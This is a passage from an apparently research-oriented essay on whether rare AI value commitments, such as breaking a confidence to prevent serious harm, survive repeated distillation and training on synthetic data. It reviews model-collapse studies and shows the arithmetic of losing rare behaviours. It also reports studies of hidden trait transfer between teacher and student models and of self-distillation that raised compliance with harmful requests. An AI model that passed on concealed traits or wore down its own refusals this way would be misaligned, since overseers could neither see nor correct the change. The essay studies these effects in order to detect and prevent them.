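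Each round updated the model on a single answer, so the rounds were much smaller than the generations in experiments on model collapse. The Qwen model reached 97% after about 120 rounds. The study shows that repeated updates in the same direction can overturn a model's initial behavior, even if each one looks harmless. Because the rounds were so small, it doesn't show that a company would lose its model's refusals by training one successor on the model's outputs.

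Harmless prompts chosen at random did not produce the effect on their own, but the researchers found some harmless prompts that did. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones changed more.

### What could carry a rare commitment

None of these studies tested the transfer of a rare, benign exception. In most of them, a system prompt or a change to the teacher's internal activity kept the trait active the whole time the teacher wrote its data. The careful exception would usually be dormant. The French experiment shows that a dormant rule can still pass to a student, but that rule had a simple trigger and the teacher had been trained on it directly. Feng and colleagues suspect that simple traits pass most easily when training limits how much the student can change, and they regard the transfer of more complex behavior as an open question.

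A student would be most likely to pick up a rare behavior that its training text doesn't show if it started from the same weights as its teacher and trained on the teacher's probabilities for a large amount of text. This could happen when a company builds successive versions on one base model. The most common kind of distillation can't fully meet these conditions, because the student is smaller than the teacher and can't share all its weights. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 into Qwen started from different weights, used little data and didn't have o1's full probabilities, so their student was unlikely to pick up such a behavior.

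A general concern about harm seems more likely to pass from teacher to student, and the student could then work out the exception for itself. But the broader caution that students learned in *Imprinting* might lead the student to report people who were only venting.

Losses from incomplete transfer would also compound over generations. Suppose the first model makes the exception in 97% of dangerous situations and each student inherits a quarter of its teacher's rate. If nothing else supports the exception, the rate falls to 24%, 6% and 1.5% over three generations. If each student inherits 61%, the highest reliable ratio König and colleagues measured, the rate is still 22% after three generations. Hidden transfer would therefore delay the loss but not prevent it. König and colleagues measured only one round, so the ratios might change from one generation to the next.

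A direct test could follow the design of *Imprinting*. Researchers would train two copies of a teacher, one with the careful exception and one that never repeats a secret, and have both answer the same everyday prompts. They would then train matching students on the answers and compare how the students respond to credible threats and to harmless venting.

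## Whether real training pipelines meet the conditions for loss

The argument's last premise is that nothing in real training restores a rare behavior after one generation has lost it. Many experiments on model collapse satisfy this premise by design, because they train each model only on its predecessor's latest outputs. Companies seldom train that way, so whether the premise holds for them depends on whether the other data in each new training set contains the behavior.

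### Discarding old data or keeping it

A developer using replacement discards all earlier data and trains the next model only on the newest model's outputs. With accumulation, the developer adds those outputs to all the earlier data, including the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that this choice can decide whether errors keep growing. A simplified version of their proof uses a model that learns a single number by averaging $T$ noisy measurements. Its estimate $\hat\mu_1$ is off by some noise $\varepsilon_1$, which has variance $\sigma^2/T$. The model then generates $T$ new measurements scattered around its own estimate, and their average is off by fresh noise $\varepsilon_2$, and so on. Under replacement, each estimate is the previous one plus new noise, so the errors add up:

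$$\hat\mu_n=\hat\mu_{n-1}+\varepsilon_n,\qquad \text{expected squared error}=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,n$$

Under accumulation, the new batch makes up only $1/n$ of the data. The other batches already average to $\hat\mu_{n-1}$, so the new noise moves the estimate by only $\varepsilon_n/n$:

$$\hat\mu_n=\frac{(n-1)\hat\mu_{n-1}+(\hat\mu_{n-1}+\varepsilon_n)}{n}=\hat\mu_{n-1}+\frac{\varepsilon_n}{n},\qquad \text{expected squared error}=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

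After 100 generations, the expected error is 100 times the original if each generation's data replace the earlier data, but only 1.63 times if the data accumulate, even though the original data then make up just 1% of the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for linear regression. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of statistical models.

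Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pre-trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose when each model's synthetic stories replaced the earlier training data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Adding stories also makes the training set larger, so the team tried replacing the old data with equally large sets of new synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which means that size explained only part of the benefit of keeping the old data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit did not depend on keeping human-written data.

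A developer who keeps all the data may still be unable to train on all of it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, studied this case by training each model on a fixed-size random sample of the growing pool. In five settings, two of them with language models, the error ended up between those of the other two cases and usually leveled off. The final version, *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), describes the decline as slow and gradual. Liu and Han found that one of the team's pipelines replayed random numbers, which may have exaggerated the damage in the language experiments.

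Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) argue in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that the middle case is closest to what companies do. They compared the published training data for successive Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers reused older datasets and added new web text. For example, Phi-2 reused the code, programming forum posts and synthetic textbooks from Phi-1.5. There is less evidence after 2023, when developers largely stopped publishing such details.

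The calculation for the careful exception about dangerous secrets extends to all three cases. The original rate is again 1 in 10,000, and each student copies perfectly. In the middle case, a training set drawn from $n$ equal batches includes any given example with probability $1/n$. The table shows the chance that a model never makes the exception.

| Conversations per generation | How the developer builds the next training set | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
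|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Replacement | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Accumulation, fixed-size sample | 37% | 58% | 60% |
| 10,000 | Accumulation, all data | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 50,000 | Replacement | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 50,000 | Accumulation, fixed-size sample | 0.7% | 7% | 8% |
| 50,000 | Accumulation, all data | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If a developer trains each model on all the accumulated data, only the first sample matters, because even a single exception in it stays in the training set. If each model instead trains on a fixed-size sample of that data, it may miss the exception, but a later model may still draw it because the old examples remain in the pool. Accumulation therefore undermines the last premise. It can't help with the first column, though, because it can't recover an example that the first sample never contained.

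### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers disagree about how worrying this is, partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern the model's average error on real data: that it jumps sharply, that it rises at all, or that it grows without limit. A fourth is that extra training data help less than they used to. The other four describe changes to the model's distribution: its variance shrinks to zero, distinct groups blur together or vanish, rare items disappear, or the model begins producing things that never occurred in the original data.

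Different definitions of collapse can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

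Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all that new synthetic data replaces all earlier data. In practice, developers keep earlier data, add to it, and filter their training sets better. In the simple resampling model, the number of generations until only one item remains also grows with the amount of data. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of all public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

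This is a good answer to the prediction that AI models will become useless, but a much weaker one to the worry about values, because a rare behavior can disappear long before everything else does. If each generation trains on 10,000 conversations that replace the previous generation's, the careful exception has a 53% chance of being gone after two generations.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect average error to stay under control, but they also forecast that real tail data "will be lost", and say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They knew of no work connecting the definitions that aren't about average error to the different ways of building a training set. The table above connects the two for one idealized behavior, but only under the assumptions that copying is perfect and the developer never throws away the first conversations.

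### When mixing in real data isn't enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion about mixtures. They studied regression on a combination of real and synthetic data, where the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong relationship. If the model has to learn $d$ quantities from $n$ examples, a share $p_2$ of them synthetic, its error on real data is approximately

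$$E\approx\sigma^2\frac{d}{n}+p_2^2c^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c^2$ measures how wrong the synthetic relationship is. More data shrink the first term but not the second. With unlimited data, the model settles a fraction $p_2$ of the way from the true relationship to the wrong one, and squaring that distance gives $p_2^2c^2$.

If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, the error can never fall below 0.01 when 10% of the training set is synthetic. Real data alone would reach that level with 100 examples per quantity. With 1% synthetic data the floor is 0.0001, which would matter only with more than 10,000 examples per quantity. So the finding that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse is correct if collapse means that more data eventually stop helping, but it doesn't mean that a model trained on 1% synthetic data is bad.

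Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a language model with 124 million parameters on a mix of real and generated stories. (Here too, a language model had written the "real" stories.) Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the model's improvement. The researchers expect the improvement to level off with enough data.

The two proofs are compatible because they assume different errors. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, the only error in the synthetic data is sampling noise, which larger batches reduce. Dohmatob and colleagues assume an error that always points the same way. A low sampling temperature or a one-sided filter would produce that kind of error. Suppose 10% of a student's examples of dangerous secrets come from a model that always stays silent, and the rest from one that makes the exception 97% of the time. A perfect copier will make the exception about 87% of the time, however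 many examples it sees.

Larger language models also get worse when they train only on their own text. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) put two open OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, through three rounds of self-training. In each round, the current model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. They tried starting each text from nothing, from the first 3 tokens of an existing document, or from the first 64.

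After three rounds, both models were worse in all three conditions. The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger one's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original corpus rose in every case. Some intermediate results did not worsen. After one round, for example, the larger model's perplexity improved slightly, and keeping only texts of middling perplexity left the smaller model's average unchanged. When the team instead continued training on a billion tokens from existing corpora, the smaller model improved and the larger one stayed about the same, so the decline came mostly from the generated text rather than the extra training.

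These declines are real but small, and they show that collapse isn't limited to toy models. But the experiment used nearly pure replacement, so it doesn't show how the same models would have performed if each round had included some of their old data.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to test mixtures of synthetic and ordinary data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages on their own were no better than ordinary ones.

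Synthetic textbooks did worse than rephrased pages. A model trained only on the textbooks had notably higher loss, and small training runs did best when textbooks made up less than 5% of the mix. Kang and colleagues generated the textbooks from keywords, but each rephrased page started from a whole document. This probably explains much of the difference, since a whole document supplies facts and unusual details that a generator given only keywords has to produce without a source.

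The benefit also depends on how much real data a developer has. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on instructions and responses, a little synthetic data helped when there were about 1,000 real examples or fewer. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always did harm, and in some cases removing all the synthetic data helped more than doubling the real data. Seddik and colleagues likewise concluded from their mathematical model that a developer must choose the amount of synthetic data carefully.

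Kang and colleagues studied only one generation and judged it by average loss. They noticed that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower range of words. The ordinary web pages had the widest range but didn't produce the best models, so a developer who optimized for loss would have accepted the narrowing.

### What a good average can hide

Losing a rare behavior hardly changes a model's average error. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, its replies average 500 tokens, and dangerous secrets come up in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. Then its rate of making the careful exception falls from 97% to 1%. If we treat each response as a choice between disclosing and staying silent, the added loss per dangerous secret is

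$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.01}+0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.99}\approx 4.3$$

Averaged over 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, that is less than one millionth per token, which raises the model's perplexity from 10 to about 10.00001. In the OLMo-2 experiment, the smaller model's perplexity rose by at least 0.8, a change tens of thousands of times larger. A model could lose this exception and a great many others and still stay within a bound that lets the error grow by 64%.

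Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on 200,000 photographs of faces. With accumulation, the error rose much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces still varied in major ways, such as gender. But the generators no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

Averaging over many runs hides losses too. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer carries out only one sequence of training runs, so the average over many hypothetical sequences is a poor guide to what will happen in that one. Under replacement, for example, the average rate of the careful exception stays the same even though the exception eventually disappears from most sequences.

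### What anchors a trained value

Accumulation works because each new model is still trained on the old data, so it can preserve only the behaviors those data contain. Human writing contains "wrung" and rhetorical questions, so a developer who keeps plenty of it has a good chance of preserving both. But human writing may not contain the particular way a developer trains an assistant to handle dangerous secrets. The written specification of how the model should act and the post-training data preserve that behavior, provided that the developer uses them again in every generation. This is an inference from the results on accumulation, and none of the experiments above tested it.

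However, human text probably does anchor the general idea that a life can matter more than a secret, because people have written a good deal about when to break a confidence, including in court rulings and professional codes. It's less likely to settle how an office assistant should judge a threat, whom to tell and how much to reveal.

Simple arithmetic shows why the content of the anchor matters. Suppose a share $h$ of a student's examples of dangerous secrets come from a fixed source that makes the careful exception at rate $a$, and the rest come from the previous model. If $c_t$ is the model's rate in generation $t$, then

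$$c_{t+1}=(1-h)\,c_t+h\,a,\qquad c_t=a+(1-h)^t(c_0-a)$$

so the rate always ends up at $a$, and $h$ affects only how long that takes. Let $h$ be 10%, and suppose that people in human-written text make the exception 40% of the time. A model that starts at 97% will be down to 60% after ten generations, and the human text is what pulls it down. If the fixed source is instead a set of the developer's own examples with a rate of 97%, the model stays at 97%. Even a model that had fallen to 10% would be back to 67% within ten generations.

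Not every model has to train on the fixed source directly. Wu and colleagues prove that a model trained only on another model's outputs can avoid collapse if that other model gets its information only from stable sources. A student could therefore inherit a rare behavior from such a teacher, at least to the extent that the behavior appears in the student's training sample.

Other companies' models are a less dependable source. Vu and colleagues found that models that train on one another's text can pick up material missing from their own original data, but their performance also becomes more similar. If that carries over to values, a commitment that one company trained into its model would tend to disappear as the models became more alike.

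Post-training has several stages, and the anchor has to be in one that affects values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for that stage in *Value Drifts* by following Llama and Qwen models through post-training. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions about 11 disputed topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed.

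Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, had the largest effect. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, its answers became more supportive of immigration. In both cases, the model moved toward the most common stance in its training examples. About 72% of the relevant responses in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

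Both datasets consist largely of a model's responses to ordinary requests, and neither was built to teach opinions about immigration. This is therefore also an example of students picking up a teacher's stances from everyday data in a single generation. A developer who taught a model its values and then fine-tuned its successor on a similar general-purpose dataset could overwrite those values unintentionally.

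The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favor the better of two responses. Bhatia and colleagues report that training on two standard datasets seldom changed a model's stances much, although one method raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 percentage points. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the better and worse responses usually took the same stance and differed in style. When they built pairs with opposite stances, one method raised supportive answers about immigration by 53 points, while another still had almost no effect.

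This suggests that later training would restore the careful exception only if some of its pairs contrast a careful disclosure with silence and the method is suitable. But a stance on immigration is a default opinion that a model can show in every relevant answer. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test a commitment that appears only when someone is in danger.

Google DeepMind researchers found similar evidence in Gemini. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), they report that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They had expected otherwise, and they warn that the result may not apply to other models or future versions of Gemini.

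In a follow-up on why filters fail, the Google DeepMind team found that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often did surprisingly little to remove the trait. Fine-tuning data can evidently pass on a trait without containing obvious examples of it. That might help a good exception survive, but it also means that a developer can't tell which behaviors a dataset will preserve just by reading it.

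Whether companies reuse these anchors is harder to establish. Vu and colleagues documented reuse mostly of large pre-training collections, which doesn't show that developers also reuse the smaller sets that teach a model its values. Anthropic at least has a stable written source in Claude's constitution. It is about 20,000 words long and plays a part in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. Li and colleagues found that training on documents about such a text can also influence a model's values.

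But Claude helps turn the constitution into training data, so the fixed text reaches the next model partly through the current model's judgment. Suppose the current model has lost the exception that allows breaking a confidence to prevent serious harm. Given a passage about respecting privacy and preventing serious harm, it could write a hundred conversations in which the assistant keeps every secret. Training on those conversations would pass the loss on to the next model, even though the developer meant the data to prevent it. Examples saved from an earlier generation can't drift in this way, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought of at the time.

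## How rare behaviors can be kept and their loss detected

A developer can choose the prompts, how many replies to sample from the teacher, how to filter them, and what the student learns from each one. Each of these choices prevents a different kind of loss.

### Writing prompts for rare situations

The simplest remedy is to give the teacher rare situations more often than users do. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 ordinary conversations and adds 500 in which someone confides a credible threat. The teacher makes the careful exception in 97% of such cases, so the expected number of good examples rises from 1 to 486. Collecting that many good examples from ordinary use would take almost 5 million conversations.

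For the earlier student whose prior counts for as much as 10 examples and favors the exception 20% of the time, one good example raised the conditional rate to 27%. The 500 targeted prompts raise it to about 95%.

The developer has to repeat this in every generation. If each new teacher answers the prompts and every student starts from the same base model, the rate falls a little each time, to about 83% after ten generations. If the developer instead saves the first teacher's replies and reuses them, the rate stays at 95%.

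The developer should also add harmless venting, especially remarks that are hard to tell from real threats. Otherwise, the 500 extra threats could raise the share of credible threats among violent remarks in the training set from about 1% to over 80%.

Much of this work can be automated. Liu and colleagues gave a model a specification of each of the 66 values in their study and had it generate 5,000 training examples per value. One of the values was "non-condescending engagement", so the method isn't limited to obvious dangers. But someone still has to name the values first.

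### Growing the training set

A larger sample is less likely to miss a rare behavior, but over enough generations even a small chance of missing it adds up. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, worked out how fast the sample has to grow to prevent this. They studied learners who sample from the posterior and choose among a finite number of languages. Every learner in the chain adopts the original language with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if learner $t$ sees

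$$m_t=\frac{4}{d^2}\ln\frac{nt}{\varepsilon p}$$

examples. Here $n$ is the number of possible languages, $p$ is the prior probability of the original one, and $d$ measures how much its sentences differ from those of the most similar alternative.

Suppose two rules about confidences lead to different behavior in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, so $d^2$ is about 1/5,000. If the careful rule has a prior probability of 40% and the developer accepts a 5% risk of losing it, the first generation needs about 92,000 conversations, and the hundredth needs only twice as many.

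The sample can grow this slowly because the chance of drawing no dangerous secret shrinks exponentially with sample size. Increasing the sample slightly each generation is therefore enough to keep the sum of these chances small, even over infinitely many generations. The formula is also conservative, since the true risk of ever losing the careful rule in this example is about 1 in 10,000, far below the 5% the developer accepted.

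*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* derives a stricter condition because it concerns models that estimate a continuous quantity, such as an average. Each generation $t$ adds a random error with variance proportional to $1/n_t$, where $n_t$ is its sample size, and later generations don't correct this error. The total error therefore stays bounded only if the sum of $1/n_t$ does. Growing the sample size in proportion to $t^{1+s}$ is enough for any $s$ above zero, though growth in proportion to $t$ is slightly too slow. The table uses $s=0.5$ and starts both schedules at the same size.

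| What the learner has to recover | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two distinct rules | 92,000 | 138,000 | 184,000 |
| A continuous quantity | 92,000 | 2.9 million | 92 million |

The two results are compatible because a learner who picks the right rule from a short list passes on no error, whereas one who estimates a rate is almost always slightly off, and the next learner starts from that estimate. When Chazelle and Wang replaced their finite list with bell curves, they too needed roughly linear growth. Logarithmic growth was nearly enough again when learners picked their teachers at random instead of always learning from the latest.

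The careful exception has features of both cases, because a model either has such a rule or doesn't, but can follow it more or less reliably. For the number of generations that developers are likely to train, the size of the sample matters more than its growth. In the two-rule example, with a fixed sample of 92,000 conversations per generation, the risk of losing the careful rule within 100 generations would be only about 0.6%.

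Increasing the sample size is much less effective against bias. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, if the bias shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the sample has to grow faster than $t^2$. If the bias stays the same however much data there is, as it does with a sampling temperature of 0.9, no rate of growth is enough.

### Filters that recognize the behavior

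Developers often use a verifier, such as another model or a computer program, to check synthetic data before training on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyzed when this helps. Suppose the teacher is wrong with probability $p$, and the verifier keeps a correct example with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering if $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$, or equivalently if

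$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues proved that a simple student trained on unlimited data to choose between two labels becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below this breakdown point, but always chooses the wrong label if $p$ is above it.

For the careful exception, $\phi$ and $\psi$ must describe how the verifier judges replies to dangerous secrets. Suppose it wrongly classifies careful disclosure as a privacy violation, and keeps only 2% of careful disclosures but 98% of silent replies. The breakdown point is then 2%, which is below the 3% rate at which the teacher wrongly stays silent. After filtering, about 60% of replies to dangerous secrets are silent, although the teacher made the exception 97% of the time. If the verifier made no other mistakes, it would still judge about 9,999 of every 10,000 conversations correctly.

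*Beyond Model Collapse* shows that verification can help but that choosing a verifier is difficult. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix. For 60% of matrices, at least one of the model's 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the truth, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19%. Training on 10 million unchecked answers produced a worse model than the original, while using a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

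In another experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries and a verifier selected which ones to train on. When Llama-3 was the verifier, its selections were about as useful as random ones, even though it had been fine-tuned to write better summaries than Llama-2. Llama-2's own selections did improve the next model, but it selected the summaries that were most predictable to it, which would be a poor way to protect unusual behavior.

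A filter can preserve one feature of the data and miss another. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the task-based filter sustained sentence structure but didn't stop verbs from becoming regular. A developer should therefore check a verifier against known good and bad examples of each behavior that matters.

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

When a student learns from sampled text, it sees only the option that the teacher chose at each step. Suppose the teacher suggests leaving out a private detail in 0.1% of conversations about an absent person. A sample of 100 such conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such suggestion. If the student also gets the teacher's probabilities, it can learn from every one of the 100 conversations that the teacher had about a 0.1% chance of making the suggestion.

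One version of this training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call off-policy, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_T(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\big(P_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply sampled from the teacher, and $D$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities $P_S$ are from the teacher's $P_T$. (In their experiments, the teacher also saw some extra text.) The formula compares the two models only on the prompts the developer used and along the replies the teacher sampled. If none of those replies contains the suggestion, the student can learn how often to begin one, but gets no direct lesson in how to finish it. And if none of the prompts contains a dangerous secret, the probabilities give no direct evidence about how to respond to one.

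Full probabilities therefore help most with rare responses to common situations, while targeted prompts help with usual responses to rare situations. Using both methods would cover both cases.

Matching probabilities can also copy small unwanted shifts. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' repeated self-distillation experiments, the teacher's extra text came from a simulated user who accepted refusals and gave positive feedback. Compliance with harmful requests still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Mixing random harmless prompts into the harmful ones didn't prevent this kind of erosion.

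Better data may not be enough to keep rare behaviors if each student is smaller than its teacher. *Information-Theoretic Reliability–Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) studies this case with a theoretical model. In the model, reliability and safety traits settle at a stable value if the loss of parameters per generation stays below a critical level, but repeated distillation erases them if the loss is above it. The model describes broad tendencies, so it gives no threshold for losing a single exception to them.

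### How many conversations a test needs

If a rare behavior occurs in a fraction $p$ of ordinary conversations, the chance that a developer never sees it in $n$ test conversations is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So 30,000 conversations without the behavior give 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, if a model handles 100 different credible threats well, its failure rate on threats of that kind is probably below 3%.

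Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs roughly

$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations from each model.

| What the developer measures | Old model | New model | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful exceptions among all conversations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 471,000 |
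| Careful exceptions among dangerous secrets | 90% | 45% | 13 |
| Careful exceptions among dangerous secrets | 97% | 90% | 191 |
| Suggestions among conversations about an absent person | 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

If dangerous secrets come up once in 9,000 conversations, the top two rows describe the same loss, but targeted prompts reveal it with a tiny fraction of the data. The formula underestimates the number of prompts needed when samples are as small as 13, so two or three dozen per model would be safer.

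Targeted prompts help much less in the last row, because the situation is already common. Importance sampling could help there. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. A developer could estimate how often a rare good behavior occurs in the same way, by altering the model to produce it more often.

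Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a test needs varied prompts. The prompts should also cover many different threats, not only many wordings of one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six versions of each of 30 questions but counted each question, not each version, as an independent observation. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from the same model, which shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

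Kaplan then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behavior, the overall score didn't change, although two of the seven clearly did.

One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers showed no change even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and shifted only at 90%. With reasoning off, they changed steadily as the harmful share grew. Tests of the careful exception should therefore cover both settings.

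### Losses nobody thought to test

A few dozen prompts are enough only if someone knows which situation to put in them. Replaying real conversations depends less on knowing this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, removed a reply by the old model and had a new model write another. They used the new replies to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared these predictions with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

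OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst for GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The careful exception is more common than that, but a developer could easily mistake a halving of its rate for prediction error. Replaying the same conversations with both models would remove some of this error, and 1.3 million conversations would contain about 130 dangerous secrets.

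Someone would still have to notice that a behavior had been lost. Auditors who look for misbehavior could easily overlook a model that keeps a dangerous secret, because keeping secrets is usually right. A developer could instead replay conversations with the old and new models, flag every one in which their responses differ greatly, and have people review a sample. This wouldn't require a list of values, although most of the differences would probably be harmless.

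Developers can use a small test to forecast rare behaviors in a larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the ten test queries most likely to produce a behavior. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. A developer could forecast wrongful silence in the same way. But the method assumes that test queries resemble real ones, and it can't forecast wrongful silence from a test set that contains no dangerous secrets.

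In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare events in stages. They start with random prompts, keep the ones that push a model furthest toward some behavior, generate variations of those and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, four stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long replies.

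Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the estimates don't apply directly to real users. The search also needs a score that rises gradually as a reply gets closer to the behavior. Reply length provides such a score, but it's hard to say what would count as halfway to a careful exception.

### An experiment on lost commitments

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows a rare value commitment through several generations. The closest experiment is *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows one strong, harmless trait through ten generations of distillation in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used a probe, a test for the trait in a model's internal activity. The probe's score fell sharply in the first generation and then more and more slowly, reaching 0.575 of the teacher's score in the tenth. If the trend continued, it would still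 be 0.45 of the teacher's score after 100 generations.

This is encouraging, because the trait would fade much faster if each student inherited only a fixed share of its teacher's trait. But every student started again from the same base model, the trait was strong instead of rare, and three selected chains aren't enough to tell whether the decline would ever stop. A probe may also find a trait that no longer affects what the model does.

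*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares released models and reports that measured values are more tightly clustered in later GPT, Qwen and Llama models. Those models also differ in size, data and post-training, so the comparison can't show how much training on earlier models' outputs contributed to the clustering.

In a direct test, researchers could train a small open model as the first teacher on two rules, each with an exception. One rule is to keep confidences unless someone is in credible danger. The other, which is arbitrary, is to write recipes as numbered steps unless they contain saffron, in which case the model writes them as a paragraph. The teacher should follow both exceptions about 97% of the time.

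In each of ten generations, the current model would reply to 10,000 messages drawn at random from a large pool. Dangerous secrets and requests for saffron recipes would each make up 3 in 10,000 messages in the pool. The researchers would then train a fresh copy of the base model on the replies. They would sample at temperature 1 and give every request its own seed, so that neither selection nor replayed random numbers could affect the result.

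If a training set is expected to contain three examples of a situation, there is a 5% chance that it contains none. If a student loses an exception exactly when its training set contains no examples of it, 40% of chains will have lost the exception by the tenth generation. With 30 chains, the researchers could probably tell the difference between losing the saffron exception in 40% of chains and losing the careful one in 10%.

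Another 30 chains would include 500 targeted prompts for each exception in every generation, and 30 more would continue from the previous model's weights instead of starting afresh. That makes 900 training runs, which is feasible with small models. Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 chains for their study of how data affect drift.

The researchers would test every generation on 100 credible threats, 100 harmless remarks that sound violent, and 100 threats with a vague reminder to consider everyone's safety. They would write matching tests for recipes and keep all these prompts out of the training data. They would also run chains from a teacher that never learned either exception, to see how often the base model protects people without being taught to.

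If the two exceptions disappeared equally often, that would be good evidence that a value commitment can be as fragile as an arbitrary habit. If the careful exception survived even in chains whose training sets had missed it, but not in the control chains, students would probably be reconstructing it from other things the teacher had passed on. When students lost it, the researchers could check whether those students kept every secret, as the premise about simpler rules implies, or responded erratically.

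A separate team could also train a third exception into the first teacher without telling the people who run the tests. If later models lost it, the team could see how well the testers detect the loss of a commitment they never thought to look for.
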